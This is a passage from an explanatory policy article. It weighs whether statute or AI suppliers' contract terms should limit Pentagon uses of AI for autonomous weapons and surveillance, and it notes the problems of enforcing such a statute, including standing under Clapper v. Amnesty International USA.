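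As Basumallik and colleagues explain, last year's defence act already requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days when it waives its directive on autonomous weapons, and to give its reasons. If a waiver weakened a contractual restriction tied to the directive, Congress would therefore learn of the waiver even if the supplier did not.

### Should public law set the limit?

Public law has a clear advantage over a supplier's contract when the customer is a state, because a statute applies whichever company supplies the model. An agency cannot avoid it by switching from Anthropic to Google. Some of the people most at risk from surveillance or an air strike can also vote for the legislators who write the law, while none of them have a say in the contract.

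However, the government would be writing limits on its own conduct and may write weak ones. Legislators also move slowly. By December 2026 the Pentagon had been demanding "any lawful use" terms for about a year, and Congress had passed none of these bills. Until it does, a supplier's restriction may be the only limit on a harmful but lawful use. Congress could therefore set minimum limits for everyone and let suppliers refuse uses that the law allows. GSA's March draft would have taken that choice away from suppliers.

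A statute also needs someone to enforce it. The Senate committee's bill would make the Pentagon's testing office check that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions, but the Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Secret surveillance is even harder to challenge. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs could not challenge a surveillance law because they could not show that the government had intercepted, or was about to intercept, their communications. A ban on AI surveillance could fail in the same way unless Congress also gave an independent inspector or court access to records of the searches.
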